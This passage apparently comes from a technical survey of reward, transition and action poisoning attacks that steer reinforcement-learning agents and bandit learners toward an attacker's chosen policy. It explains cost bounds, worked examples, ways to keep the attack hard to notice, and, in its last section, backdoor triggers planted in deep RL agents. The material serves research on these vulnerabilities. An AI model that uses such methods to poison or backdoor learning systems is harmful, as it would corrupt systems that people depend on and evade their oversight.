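Both papers also consider an agent whose rewards are unknown. In the 2008 version, the interested party guesses a reward function that would explain the agent's behavior and offers incentives that would work if the guess were right. If the agent does something else, that rules out the guess and usually many others. Zhang and Parkes needed very few rounds in experiments with up to 20 states and five actions. Zhang and colleagues tried their method on a simulated ad network and extended it to target policies that prescribe actions in only some states. Dufton and Larson, in *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, extended the framework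 to several agents in one environment, where every agent experiences any change the interested party makes.

Changing transitions also began as a teaching method. *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a child learning to ride a bicycle. Promising candy makes the child try harder but doesn't help with balance, whereas training wheels change how the bicycle responds, and the parent can raise them gradually. Between the learner's updates, the paper's teacher changes the transition probabilities and leaves the rewards alone. The teacher minimizes an objective that combines the size of these changes with the learner's distance from the desired policy.

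Rabinovich and colleagues report that the incentives of Zhang and colleagues could not produce certain behaviors in one of their test environments. One limit of incentives attached to states is that they can't distinguish between two actions that lead to the same states with the same probabilities.

### The attacker's version

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, turned policy teaching into an attack. Their attacker can lower rewards as well as raise them and can treat each action in a state separately. The attacker has no budget but wants to change as little as possible to avoid detection. The conference paper covers agents that maximize average reward and attacks that change either rewards or transitions. The longer journal version adds discounted rewards and attacks that change both at once.

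The simplest victim is a planning agent, which receives a complete description of its environment and computes the best policy from it. The attacker alters the description before the agent plans. An attacker can use the same altered environment against an agent that is still learning by trial and error, but must keep making the changes as the agent acts.

In a simple example, an agent moves between two states, A and B, and receives a reward of 1 for each step in A and 0 for each step in B. At each step it chooses "stay" or "switch", and with probability 0.1 the opposite happens. The best policy is to stay in A and switch in B, which keeps the agent in A for 90% of its steps and gives an average reward of 0.9 per step. The attacker wants the agent to do the reverse, switching in A and staying in B, which gives an average of 0.1.

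Classic reward shaping cannot teach an agent a policy of the attacker's choosing, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose a designer who wants the agent to discover A sooner adds 2 to the reward for every move from B to A and subtracts 2 for every move from A to B. The numbers of moves in the two directions never differ by more than one, so the changes cancel out over a long run and every policy keeps its average reward.

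### Scores, margins and costs

Rakhsha and colleagues rate each policy $\pi$ by a score:

$$\rho(\pi) = \sum_s \mu^{\pi}(s)\, R(s, \pi(s))$$

$R(s, a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu^{\pi}(s)$ is the state distribution, the share of its steps that an agent following $\pi$ spends in $s$ in the long run. For an agent that discounts the future, early visits count for more:

$$\mu^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr[s_t = s]$$

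The factor $1 - \gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. The score is then $1 - \gamma$ times the expected total discounted reward, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a difference of 0.1 in score means a difference of 10 in expected total discounted reward. The theory assumes that every policy visits every state with positive probability.

The attack succeeds if the target policy $\pi_\dagger$ is robustly optimal with margin $\epsilon$ in the poisoned environment:

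$$\rho(\pi_\dagger) \ge \rho(\pi) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every other deterministic policy } \pi$$

Without a margin, the target policy could tie with another, and the agent might choose the other one. Zhang and Parkes had added a similar margin to their incentives for this reason.

The cost measures how far the poisoned rewards $\hat R$ and transition probabilities $\hat P$ are from the originals:

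$$\text{Cost} = \Big(\sum_{s,a}\Big(C_r\,\big|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)\big| + C_p \sum_{s'}\big|\hat P(s,a,s') - P(s,a,s')\big|\Big)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The weights $C_r$ and $C_p$ determine how much changing a reward or a transition probability adds to the attack's cost. If $C_p$ is infinite, the attacker can change only rewards, and if $C_r$ is infinite, only transitions. With $p = 1$, the cost is the sum of all changes, and as $p$ goes to infinity, it becomes the largest change to any one action in any one state. Rakhsha and colleagues consider the largest change more suitable for a planning agent.

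### Why a few comparisons are enough

With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the target policy must outperform $|A|^{|S|} - 1$ others. For 100 states and two actions, that is more than $10^{30}$ policies, too many to compare one by one. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the target's neighbors, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. There are $|S|(|A| - 1)$ of them, or 100 in this example.

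The proof starts from a target that beats every neighbor by at least $\epsilon$:

1. The target and a neighbor differ in one state, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from their actions there. The target's action must be the better one in that state if the agent follows the target afterward. Since this holds for every alternative action in every state, no policy can beat or equal the target.
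2. Now take any policy that differs from the target in several states. Because it scores less than the target, there is at least one state where changing its action to the target's raises its score.
3. Making such changes one after another produces better and better policies, until the policy differs from the target in only one state and is a neighbor.
4. That neighbor scores at least $\epsilon$ less than the target, so the policy from step 2 does too.

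In the two-state world, the target has two neighbors, "stay in both states" and "switch in both states". Each spends half its steps in A and scores 0.5. The only other competing policy is the original best one, and the attacker can ignore it as long as both neighbors score far enough below the target.

### The smallest change in rewards

To see how far the rewards must change, let $V(s)$ be the value of state $s$ under the target policy. For average reward, this is how much an agent starting in $s$ can expect to collect over time above or below the policy's average. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the same quantity if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the target policy from then on. Writing $\pi_\dagger\{s; a\}$ for the neighbor that takes action $a$ in state $s$, the scores differ by

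$$\rho(\pi_\dagger) - \rho(\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}) = \mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)\,\big[V(s) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The neighbor loses $V(s) - Q(s, a)$ each time it takes the other action in $s$, and it does so on a share $\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)$ of its steps. If the attacker changes nothing but the rewards of non-target actions, each of these rewards therefore has to fall by

$$\chi_\epsilon(s,a) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\rho(\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}) - \rho(\pi_\dagger) + \epsilon}{\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}\right)$$

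Rakhsha and colleagues show that, for every choice of $p$, this is the optimal reward attack among those that change only non-target actions. In the two-state world with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attack must cut the reward for each non-target action by $(0.5 - 0.1 + 0.1)/0.5 = 1$. This lowers the reward for staying in A from 1 to 0 and the reward for switching in B from 0 to −1.

An attacker who may also pay more for the target's actions can make do with smaller changes. Raising the rewards of the two target actions by 0.5 and lowering the other two by 0.5 creates the same margin:

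| Policy | Share of steps in A | Original score | Two rewards lowered by 1 | All four rewards changed by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in A, stay in B (target) | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Stay in both (neighbor) | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch in both (neighbor) | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stay in A, switch in B (original best) | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

If an attack is measured by its largest single change, the minimum is 0.5. If it is measured by the sum of its changes, each attack in the table totals 2, and a different attack is optimal. That attack raises the reward for staying in B by 0.56 and lowers the reward for staying in A by 0.56, for a total change of 1.11.

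Adding 1.25 to the reward for every step in B, whatever the agent does there, would also work and would obey Zhang and Parkes's rule against punishments. It would raise the target's score to 1.225 and the neighbors' scores to 1.125. This incentive is larger than any change in the attacks above because it can't be negative or depend on the action.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that attacks on rewards always have a solution in this model. However bad the target policy is, the attacker can lower the rewards of the alternatives until the target is the best policy.

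### When changing transitions is cheaper

Some attackers may find transitions easier to change than rewards. Besides inventory management, Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a conversational agent whose state is the conversation history, so anyone who takes part in the conversation influences the next state.

To make an action less attractive, the attacker can redirect it from a good state to a bad one. Moving a probability of $m$ from state $s'$ to the state with the lowest value changes two probabilities by $m$ each, which costs $2 C_p m$. The action's value falls by $\gamma m\,(V(s') - V_{\min})$. Cutting the reward by the same amount would cost $C_r \gamma m\,(V(s') - V_{\min})$. Changing transitions is therefore cheaper per unit of value if

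$$\gamma\, C_r\,\big(V(s') - V_{\min}\big) > 2\,C_p$$

In the two-state world, the value of A under the target policy is 1 higher than that of B. With equal weights, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so changing rewards takes less effort than changing transitions. With $C_r = 3$ and $C_p = 1$, the weights Rakhsha and colleagues use in their simulations, changing transitions appears to take less effort.

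However, the rule does not account for new transitions also changing how often the neighbor visits each state. If the attacker leaves the target's own actions alone, the target still scores 0.1, so with a margin of 0.1 each neighbor may score at most 0. The rule is right for "switch" in B. If that action almost always kept the agent in B, the policy that switches in both states would hardly ever reach A and would score almost exactly 0. This change has an attack cost of about 1.8, compared with 3 for cutting the reward by 1.

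Changing the transitions for "stay" in A doesn't help the attacker. The policy that stays in both states still sometimes enters A and earns nothing in B, so its score is positive if staying in A gives any positive reward. The attacker therefore has to cut that reward to 0, wherever the action leads.

### When changing transitions is not enough

The attack may have no solution if the attacker can't change rewards. A policy's score is an average of rewards, so if all rewards in the environment lie within $\epsilon$ of one another, no set of transition probabilities can put one policy ahead of the others by $\epsilon$.

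Rakhsha and colleagues give a condition that guarantees an attacker can teach the target policy by changing only the transitions. Their attack redirects non-target actions toward the state with the lowest value. It works if the target policy's action is then better than the redirected actions by at least $\epsilon(1 + D)$, where $D$ is the longest expected time the target policy takes to get from one state to another.

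The two-state world doesn't meet this condition. The target policy needs 10 steps on average to get from B to A, so the required advantage is $0.1 \times 11 = 1.1$, but the available advantage is 0.1. The construction could achieve a margin of only about 0.009.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the attacker can also change where the target's own actions lead. If the two target actions lead to A with probability 0.6 and the other two with probability 0.4, the target scores 0.6, its neighbors 0.5 and the original best policy 0.4. These scores match the last column of the table, although A still gives a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The agent is right to prefer switching in A, because "switch" now keeps it there more often than "stay" does.

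### Bounds on the cost

The main theorem of the journal version limits the cost of the best attack on a planning agent from both sides:

$$\frac{1 - \gamma + \gamma\,\delta\,\alpha}{2/C_r + \gamma\,\mathrm{sp}(V)/C_p}\;\max_{s,a}\chi_0(s,a) \;\le\; \text{Cost} \;\le\; \big\|\,C_p\, G + C_r\,(\chi_\beta - F)\,\big\|_p$$

The quantities in it are:

- $\chi_0(s,a)$: how far the target lags behind a neighbor before the attack, per visit to the state where they differ. It is $\chi_\epsilon$ with the margin set to zero.
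- $\mathrm{sp}(V)$: the difference between the highest and the lowest state value under the target policy. If it is large, redirecting an action has a large effect, so the attack may be cheap.
- $\alpha$: the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two choices of state and action. It is 1 if the agent's choices make no difference to where it goes, and 0 if two choices never lead to the same state.
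- $\delta$: the fraction of each original transition probability that the attacker must leave in place. It keeps every state reachable.
- $G$ and $F$: for each action, the total change in its transition probabilities and the resulting fall in its value, in the attack that Rakhsha and colleagues construct to prove the upper bound.
- $\chi_\beta$: the total fall in value that each non-target action needs. It uses an enlarged margin $\beta$, because the changed transitions affect how often the neighbor visits the state.

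The attack behind the upper bound first redirects actions away from the best states, as long as this takes less effort than cutting rewards and doesn't lower an action's value more than necessary. It then cuts rewards to lower the values by whatever amount is still needed. The lower bound holds for any successful attack. An attack thus takes more effort the more neighboring policies outperform the target policy, and less if changing transitions can do much harm.

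The bounds can be very loose numerically. In the two-state world with $C_r = 3$, $C_p = 1$ and the simulations' $\delta$ of 0.0001, the bounds on the largest single change are about 0.00001 and 4.8. The attack with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a cost of 1, so the upper bound is at least 4.8 times too high. The lower bound is close to zero because it is proportional to $\delta$ when $\gamma = 1$. For a discounting agent, the term $1 - \gamma$ prevents this.

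The bounds for attacks on rewards alone, from the conference paper, are simpler and tighter:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\max_{s,a}\chi_\epsilon(s,a) \;\le\; \|\hat R - R\|_p \;\le\; \|\chi_\epsilon\|_p$$

For the two-state world, the minimum attack cost is 0.5, between a lower bound of 0.1 and an upper bound of 1. The upper bound is the cost of the non-target-only attack.

### Which versions a computer can solve exactly

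If the attacker changes only rewards, each policy's state distribution stays the same. The attacker can compute these distributions in advance, and the required margin becomes a set of linear conditions on the new rewards. The problem is then convex, so standard software finds the smallest change to the rewards that works.

When the attacker can also change transitions, the state distributions become unknowns that depend on the new transition probabilities. The conditions then contain products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer convex. A solver may stop at a local minimum instead of finding the attack that requires the least change.

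Finding an attack that changes only non-target actions is a convex problem, even if the attack changes both rewards and transitions. Because the target policy's own actions keep their rewards and transitions, its state values and travel times between states stay fixed. Rakhsha and colleagues use these constants to rewrite the margin requirement as linear conditions. The problem also splits into $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent parts, one for each non-target action in each state.

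Rakhsha and colleagues approximate the unrestricted attack by solving this easier problem many times. They generate a set of modified environments in which the rewards, the transitions or both already favor the target, find the best non-target-only attack starting from each one, and keep the attack with the lowest cost. The costs they report for these attacks are therefore upper estimates, and a better search might find lower ones.

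### Simulations

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks in two small environments. In the first, four states form a chain, and the agent can go left or right. An action succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent lands in a random state. The reward is 0.5 in two states and −0.5 in a third, and the researchers varied it between −5 and 5 in the fourth. The target policy was to go right everywhere. The second environment is a navigation task with nine states and two actions in each. The reward is −2.5 in three states, 1 in two and 0 in three, and the researchers again varied it in the remaining state. They used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and measured the size of an attack by the largest change it made.

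All attacks that could change rewards succeeded in both environments for every margin up to 1, though the attack cost rose with the margin. In the chain environment, the approximate search found no transitions-only attack for margins above 0.75. The conference paper, which used average reward, put the limit at 0.85. Because both figures come from the approximate search, such attacks may still exist at larger margins.

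The joint attack required the smallest weighted change, often by a wide margin. It includes the other attacks as special cases, so if solved exactly it can never require a larger change than they do, and the simulations mainly show that the reduction can be large. Its size depends on the weights. Rakhsha and colleagues weighted a change of 1 in a reward three times as heavily as a total change of 1 in an action's transition probabilities, and a different ratio would have shifted the comparison.

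The savings required more computing time, as the researchers found when they lengthened the chain:

| Attack | 4 states | 20 states | 50 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.04 s | 0.14 s | 0.61 s |
| Joint, non-target-only | 0.06 s | 0.22 s | 0.60 s | 1.27 s |
| Transitions only | 3.09 s | 14.98 s | 46.02 s | 126.97 s |
| Joint | 8.35 s | 42.45 s | 116.01 s | 273.20 s |

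Even the slowest attack took less than five minutes with 100 states, so computing time is no obstacle for an attacker in environments of this size.

### Small worlds and an attacker who knows everything

Rakhsha and colleagues conclude that an attacker "can easily succeed in teaching any target policy to the victim under mild conditions". For attacks on rewards, the theorem supports the claim that any target policy can be taught. Whether this is easy depends on how the attacker gets the information and access that the theorem assumes.

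The model assumes that the attacker fully knows the environment, and an error about a single reward can make the attack fail. In the two-state world, suppose each step in A gives a reward of 1.3, but the attacker believes it gives 1 and lowers the two non-target rewards by 1 as before. The target policy then scores 0.13, its neighbors 0.15 and the original best policy 0.17, so the agent keeps staying in A and switching in B. The attack fails whenever the true reward exceeds 1.25. A larger margin would tolerate larger errors but require larger reward cuts. Rakhsha and colleagues leave weaker assumptions about the attacker's knowledge to future work. The elicitation method of Zhang and Parkes is one possible route, since it infers an agent's rewards from its reactions, but it still requires known transitions and repeated attempts.

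The environments are also too small to show how the attacks would work at a realistic scale. The attacker sets a separate reward or set of transition probabilities for every action in every state, which is practical with 100 states but not if the state is a camera image or a conversation. The attacker would then need a rule that changes rewards for many states at once, and neither the lemma about neighbors nor the cost bounds show how precisely such a rule could steer an agent. Rakhsha and colleagues mention large and continuous environments as another open problem.

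An attack that makes only small changes could also be noticed, and the simulations don't test this because they include no detector. In the two-state world, an agent that used to earn 0.9 per step would earn 0.1 after the attack that lowers two rewards by 1, and anyone watching its earnings would see the drop. The attack that changes all four rewards by 0.5 hides the damage better, because the agent appears to earn 0.6 but earns only 0.1 by the original rewards.

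An attacker may not need to prescribe an action in every state. Someone who wants a warehouse to run out of one product doesn't care how it orders the rest, and leaving those actions open could let the attack succeed with smaller changes. Policy teaching for friendly purposes has moved in this direction. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues describe their problem as a dual to reward poisoning. Their designer accepts any policy from a permitted set and looks for a small change to the rewards that makes every nearly optimal policy both permitted and good by the original rewards.

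## How is an agent steered while it is still learning?

An agent that learns by trial and error, unlike a planning agent, has no description of its environment that an attacker could falsify in advance. It learns only from the rewards and states that follow its actions, so Rakhsha and colleagues place the attacker between the agent and the environment. The attacker first computes a poisoned environment in which the target policy is best, then answers each of the agent's actions with a reward and next state drawn from that environment. The attacker never directly controls the agent's actions, but an agent that learns well will find the best policy for the environment it experiences, which here is the target policy.

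### Mismatch and cost

A learning agent keeps trying other actions and may never settle on one policy, so an attack can succeed to a greater or lesser degree. Rakhsha and colleagues measure this by the average mismatch, the share of the first $T$ steps in which the agent's action $a_t$ differs from the target policy's:

$$\text{AvgMiss}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{1}[a_t \neq \pi_\dagger(s_t)]$$

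The attack's cost also needs a new definition, because the attacker now has to make a change every time the agent takes an altered action. The average cost is the total size of these changes divided by the number of steps. If the attacker changes only rewards, it is

$$\text{AvgCost}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big|\hat R(s_t, a_t) - R(s_t, a_t)\big|$$

This definition changes which attack is smallest in the two-state world, where the target policy is to switch in A and stay in B. Changing all four rewards by 0.5 kept the largest single change as small as possible. But against a learner, this attack changes the reward by 0.5 at every step, because it alters the rewards of the target actions too. The non-target-only attack lowers the rewards of the other two actions by 1, so it changes the reward only when the agent deviates. Its average change per step is smaller if the agent deviates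 on fewer than half its steps. Rakhsha and colleagues use non-target-only attacks against learning agents for this reason.

### Why low regret means few deviations

Regret is the reward an agent has lost so far compared with following the best policy from the start. If $\rho^*$ is the best policy's average reward per step and $r_t$ the reward the agent receives at step $t$, then

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \rho^*\, T - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

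Some learning algorithms have sublinear regret, which means that the loss per step shrinks toward zero as learning goes on. In the poisoned environment, the best policy is the target policy, and every deviation from it adds to the regret. Rakhsha and colleagues turn this into a bound on the mismatch:

1. The target policy scores at least $\epsilon$ more than each neighbor. Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the largest share of steps that any neighbor spends in the state where it differs from the target. The identity that links scores to state values then shows that every non-target action loses the agent at least $\epsilon/\mu_{\max}$ in value.
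2. At each step, the agent's expected reward falls short of $\rho^*$ by the expected loss from deviating plus the expected rise in the value of its state. The second part is there because an agent may earn less now but reach a better state.
3. When these shortfalls are added up over all steps, the changes in state value cancel, except for the difference between the first and the last state. That difference is at most $2\|V\|_\infty$, twice the largest absolute state value under the target policy.

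The regret therefore limits the number of deviations:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AvgMiss}(T)] \le \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon\, T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] + 2\|V\|_\infty\Big)$$

In the two-state world with $\epsilon = 0.1$, both neighbors spend half their steps in the state where they differ from the target, so each deviation loses 0.2. The state values are 0.9 and −0.1, which makes the last term 1.8. The expected number of deviations is then at most five times the regret plus nine. The table applies this to an agent whose regret grows with the square root of the number of steps:

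| Steps | Regret | Bound on mismatch | Total cost, non-target-only attack | Total cost, all four rewards changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | About 10% | At most about 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | About 1% | At most about 10,000 | 500,000 |

The bound is nearly exact here because both non-target actions lose exactly 0.2. If some deviations lost much more than others, the agent would usually deviate less often than the bound allows.

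The argument is simpler for agents that discount future rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues count the steps on which such an agent takes an action that no policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one would take. Only the target policy is within that margin, so the average mismatch is this count divided by $T$.

### A better learner is cheaper to steer

The bound shrinks as the agent's regret falls, and so does the cost of a non-target-only attack. In the two-state world, an agent that chose its actions at random would deviate from the target policy on half of its steps, so the attack cost would stay at 0.5 per step and the agent would learn nothing. An agent that learns quickly soon stops taking the altered actions, and the attacker then rarely has to intervene.

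The agent's regret is low when measured against the poisoned environment. After a million steps, the agent in the table has a regret of 2,000 under the rewards it received. Its regret under the original rewards is about 792,000, because it averaged little more than 0.1 per step when it could have averaged 0.9.

The attacker can make larger changes to the rewards so that the agent deviates less often. If $\epsilon$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the attack has to lower each non-target reward by 1.6 instead of 1, but the agent then loses 0.8 instead of 0.2 per deviation. With a regret of 200, the agent would deviate about 250 times instead of 1,000, and the total change to the rewards would fall from about 1,000 to 400. This assumes that the regret stays the same, but it may not, because the rewards now cover a wider range. Larger single changes may also be easier to notice.

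An attack on transitions can slow the agent's learning. If the attacker reduces some transition probabilities almost to zero, parts of the environment become hard to reach. The regret of UCRL, one of the learning algorithms that Rakhsha and colleagues attacked, depends on how long it takes to travel between states. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore advise attackers to consider the planned number of steps when deciding how far to reduce the probabilities.

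The experiments tested the attacks in the four-state chain and the nine-state navigation task, with a margin of 0.1 and 20 runs per setting. In one set of runs, the agent used UCRL, which maximizes average reward. In the other, it used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's discounted value in each state. In both environments, the non-target-only attack made the agents follow the target policy at low cost. The unrestricted attack also changed the target actions, and its total cost grew in proportion to time, as the theory predicts.

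The average mismatch and average cost kept falling with UCRL but leveled off with Q-learning. Rakhsha and colleagues attribute this difference to exploration. Their Q-learning agent explored at a constant rate of 0.001, whereas UCRL explores less as it becomes more certain. An agent that picks one of two actions at random on 0.1% of its steps will deviate from any policy on at least 0.05% of its steps, however long it trains.

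The simulations don't directly test whether better learners can be steered with less manipulation, because the two algorithms pursue different objectives. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show which learning algorithms are most vulnerable.

### Attackers who don't know the rewards

The attacks described so far require full knowledge of the environment. Researchers had already removed this requirement for a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit. A bandit is a reinforcement-learning problem with a single state, where each action, called an arm, gives random rewards around a fixed mean. A news site faces this problem when it picks an article for each visitor and counts a click as a reward.

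*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees which arm the learner pulls and can lower the reward before the learner receives it. An attacker who knew the mean rewards could subtract each arm's lead over the target arm, plus a margin, which is the non-target-only attack for a single state. In practice, neither the attacker nor the learner knows the means. The attacker could instead subtract the same constant from every non-target arm, but this works only if the constant exceeds the largest lead. If two arms lead the target by 0.1 and 0.9, the attacker has to subtract more than 0.9 from both, even though just over 0.1 would be enough for the first.

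The attack that Jun and colleagues propose adjusts to the rewards as they arrive. Against a learner called ε-greedy, the attacker lowers the reward after each pull of another arm just enough to keep that arm's recorded average at least $2\beta(N)$ below the target arm's average. $N$ is the number of times the learner has pulled the target arm, and $\beta(N)$ limits how far an average of $N$ rewards is likely to be from the true mean:

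$$\beta(N) = \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\,\log\frac{K\,(\pi N)^2}{3\delta}}$$

$K$ is the number of arms, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails for some arm at some point. The attacker has to know $\sigma$ but not the arms' mean rewards. The gap protects the attack in case the target arm's early rewards are unusually high and its average later falls. With two arms, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.025$, the gap is 0.67 after one pull of the target arm, 0.11 after 100 and 0.014 after 10,000.

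The ε-greedy learner usually pulls the arm with the highest average so far, but with probability ε (not the attacker's margin here) it explores by pulling a random arm. The attack keeps the target arm's average highest, so the learner pulls other arms only when it explores. If ε falls as $1/t$, where $t$ is the round number, the learner explores only about ten times in 10,000 rounds. The attacker then rarely has to change a reward, and the total change grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In a simulation with two arms, the learner pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it.

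UCB, another standard learner, adds a bonus to each arm's average that is larger for arms it has rarely tried. It therefore keeps returning to neglected arms, and the attacker may have to act each time. Jun and colleagues add an extra margin $\Delta_0$ to the gap to delay these returns. The learner then pulls each non-target arm at most

$$2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T$$

times in $T$ rounds, with high probability. For ten million rounds and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is 147 times with $\Delta_0 = 0.1$ but only three with $\Delta_0 = 1$. In their simulation of that length, the learner pulled the worse arm in all but two rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. The total cost also fell as they increased $\Delta_0$. Most of the cost came at the beginning, when the attacker pushed the other arm's average far down.

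If the attacker knows the number of rounds $T$ in advance, Jun and colleagues can make the cost grow only as about $\sqrt{\log T}$. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) also describes an attack on UCB with a cost of this order, and proves the first lower bound on the total cost of such an attack, which shows that the attack is close to optimal.

These attacks lower the rewards of other arms because raising the target arm's reward would require a change in nearly every round. But they assume the attacker can lower a reward without limit. On a news site that counts clicks, the attacker can only delete clicks or add fake ones. Deleting every click on the other articles would make the target article look best only if visitors sometimes click on it. Jun and colleagues say bounded rewards need a new analysis.

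In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) report an attack that can mislead any bandit algorithm, even if the attacker doesn't know which one the learner uses. The attack makes the learner's regret grow linearly, while the total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically. Any algorithm with sublinear regret has to pull the best arm most of the time, and the attacker decides which arm appears best. Liu and Shroff conclude that no bandit algorithm can be both good and robust against this attacker, who sees the learner's choice before altering the reward. They note that a robust algorithm does exist if the attacker has to commit to changes for all arms before the learner chooses.

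*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends reward attacks to learners designed for arbitrary bounded rewards, which need not come from fixed distributions. It gives fake product reviews as an example of how users could supply false rewards. Such users are usually weaker than the attackers in these papers because they control only their own feedback. Jun and colleagues instead consider an attacker inside a large system that records choices and rewards in separate modules. An attacker at the point where these records are joined could see and alter all the data.

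### Learners that update in batches

If a news site collects clicks all day and updates its learner overnight, an attacker can wait until the end of the day and alter the stored rewards all at once. Liu and Shroff show that for ε-greedy and UCB, finding the smallest such change, measured by the sum of squares, is a quadratic program with linear constraints, which computers can solve efficiently. Thompson sampling is harder to attack because it draws a random plausible mean for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For this algorithm, they replace the exact condition for success with a stricter one that is easier to compute.

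The best attack on stored data can be the opposite of the best attack on a live learner. Suppose the leading article has 900 records with an average reward of 0.6, and the target article has 100 records with an average of 0.4. To put the target ahead by 0.1, the attacker has to shift the difference between the averages by 0.3. The smallest change that does this, measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes, lowers each of the leader's rewards by 0.03 and raises each of the target's by 0.27. Its size is 2.8, compared with 9 if the attacker only lowers the leader's rewards. Raising the target's rewards takes less total change because the target has few records and the attacker has to change them only once. Against a live learner, the attacker would have to keep raising them.

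### Changing the action instead of the reward

An attacker may be able to interfere with the agent's actions but not its rewards. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studies an attacker who can replace the arm the learner chose. For example, the learner might choose article 1, but the attacker makes the site show article 2. The learner attributes the visitor's reaction to article 1. If visitors like article 2 less, the learner underestimates article 1, even though every recorded reaction is genuine.

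Liu and Lai prove that, without knowing the mean rewards, such an attacker can make UCB pull a target arm very often at a logarithmic attack cost. The attacker can reassign only rewards that exist in the environment, so the attack avoids the implausible values that unlimited reward changes may produce.

### Teaching through another agent's behavior

Rewards are often internal to an agent, and transition probabilities may follow from physics that an attacker can't change. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the attacker control only over a second agent, the peer, that shares the victim's environment. During training, the attacker changes the peer's default policy just enough to make the target policy the victim's best response.

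In a small example from the paper, the peer chooses action a or b. The victim earns 1 for choosing the same action, 0 for choosing the other one, and $r$ for doing nothing. By default, the peer always chooses a, so the victim should choose a too. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing. If the peer chooses a with probability $q$, the victim's three options earn $q$, $1-q$ and $r$ on average. Doing nothing has to earn at least $\epsilon$ more than either alternative, which is possible only if $r \ge 0.5 + \epsilon$.

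With $r = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, any $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6 works, and $q = 0.6$ changes the peer's policy least. With $r = 0.5$, the peer cannot teach the victim to do nothing, however it behaves. An attacker who could change rewards would raise $r$ to $1 + \epsilon$.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether the peer can teach a given target policy. The peer's policy affects both the victim's rewards and how often the victim visits each state, so the conditions for success contain products of unknowns. The problem becomes easy if the peer has no influence on transitions. Their conservative policy search uses this fact:

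1. Calculate how often the victim would visit each state under the target policy and its neighbors, given the peer's current policy.
2. Treat these frequencies as fixed, which makes the problem convex, and solve it for a new peer policy close to the current one.
3. Recalculate the frequencies, check the true margin and repeat.

Small steps keep the fixed frequencies approximately correct. Mohammadi and colleagues tested the method on a two-agent version of the navigation task and on a warehouse where the victim orders stock and the attacker controls demand. By default, demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9. The target policy is to fill the warehouse up to seven items but no further. The method's attacks had a much lower cost than simple fixed policies for the peer. Versions that took large steps or ignored the cost did worse.

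The attacks became harder as the attacker's influence over the peer decreased. In the small example, an attacker who controls the peer only 30% of the time can't lower $q$ to 0.6, because the peer still chooses $a$ at least 70% of the time. The attacks were also harder against victims that settle for a policy further from the best one, because the target then needs a larger margin. This agrees with the finding for single agents that good learners are easier to steer.

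For continuous environments, Mohammadi and colleagues use neural networks for both the victim and the attacker's peer agent. They train the two in turn, giving the model of the victim five times as many episodes as the peer. In their test, the victim earns more the closer it gets to a goal, but the attacker wants it to stop a certain distance away. When they gave enough weight to teaching the target policy, this method taught it better than fixed or random peer behavior. In the two-dimensional version, however, the method worked about as well without training the model of the victim. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's training process, but the victim has to train alongside the peer for long enough.

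### Deep agents and hidden triggers

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to handle inputs such as camera images, for which an attacker can't set rewards state by state. Deep agents also usually lack the proven limit on regret that would make the mismatch bound useful. Much of the recent research on these agents concerns backdoors instead. A backdoored agent performs its task normally until the trigger appears, so its rewards give little sign of the attack, unlike those of an agent that always follows a bad policy.

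To plant a backdoor during training, an attacker can insert the trigger into some of the agent's observations and reward a chosen action whenever the trigger is present. According to *SleeperNets* (2024), earlier attacks used static reward poisoning, in which the altered rewards don't adjust to the rest of the agent's experience. A fixed bonus can be too small. If the chosen action earns a bonus of 1 but another action leads to later rewards worth 5 more, the agent should still prefer the other action. *SleeperNets* instead adjusts the rewards using a wider view of the agent's training, and proves that in the limit the attack succeeds and remains stealthy.

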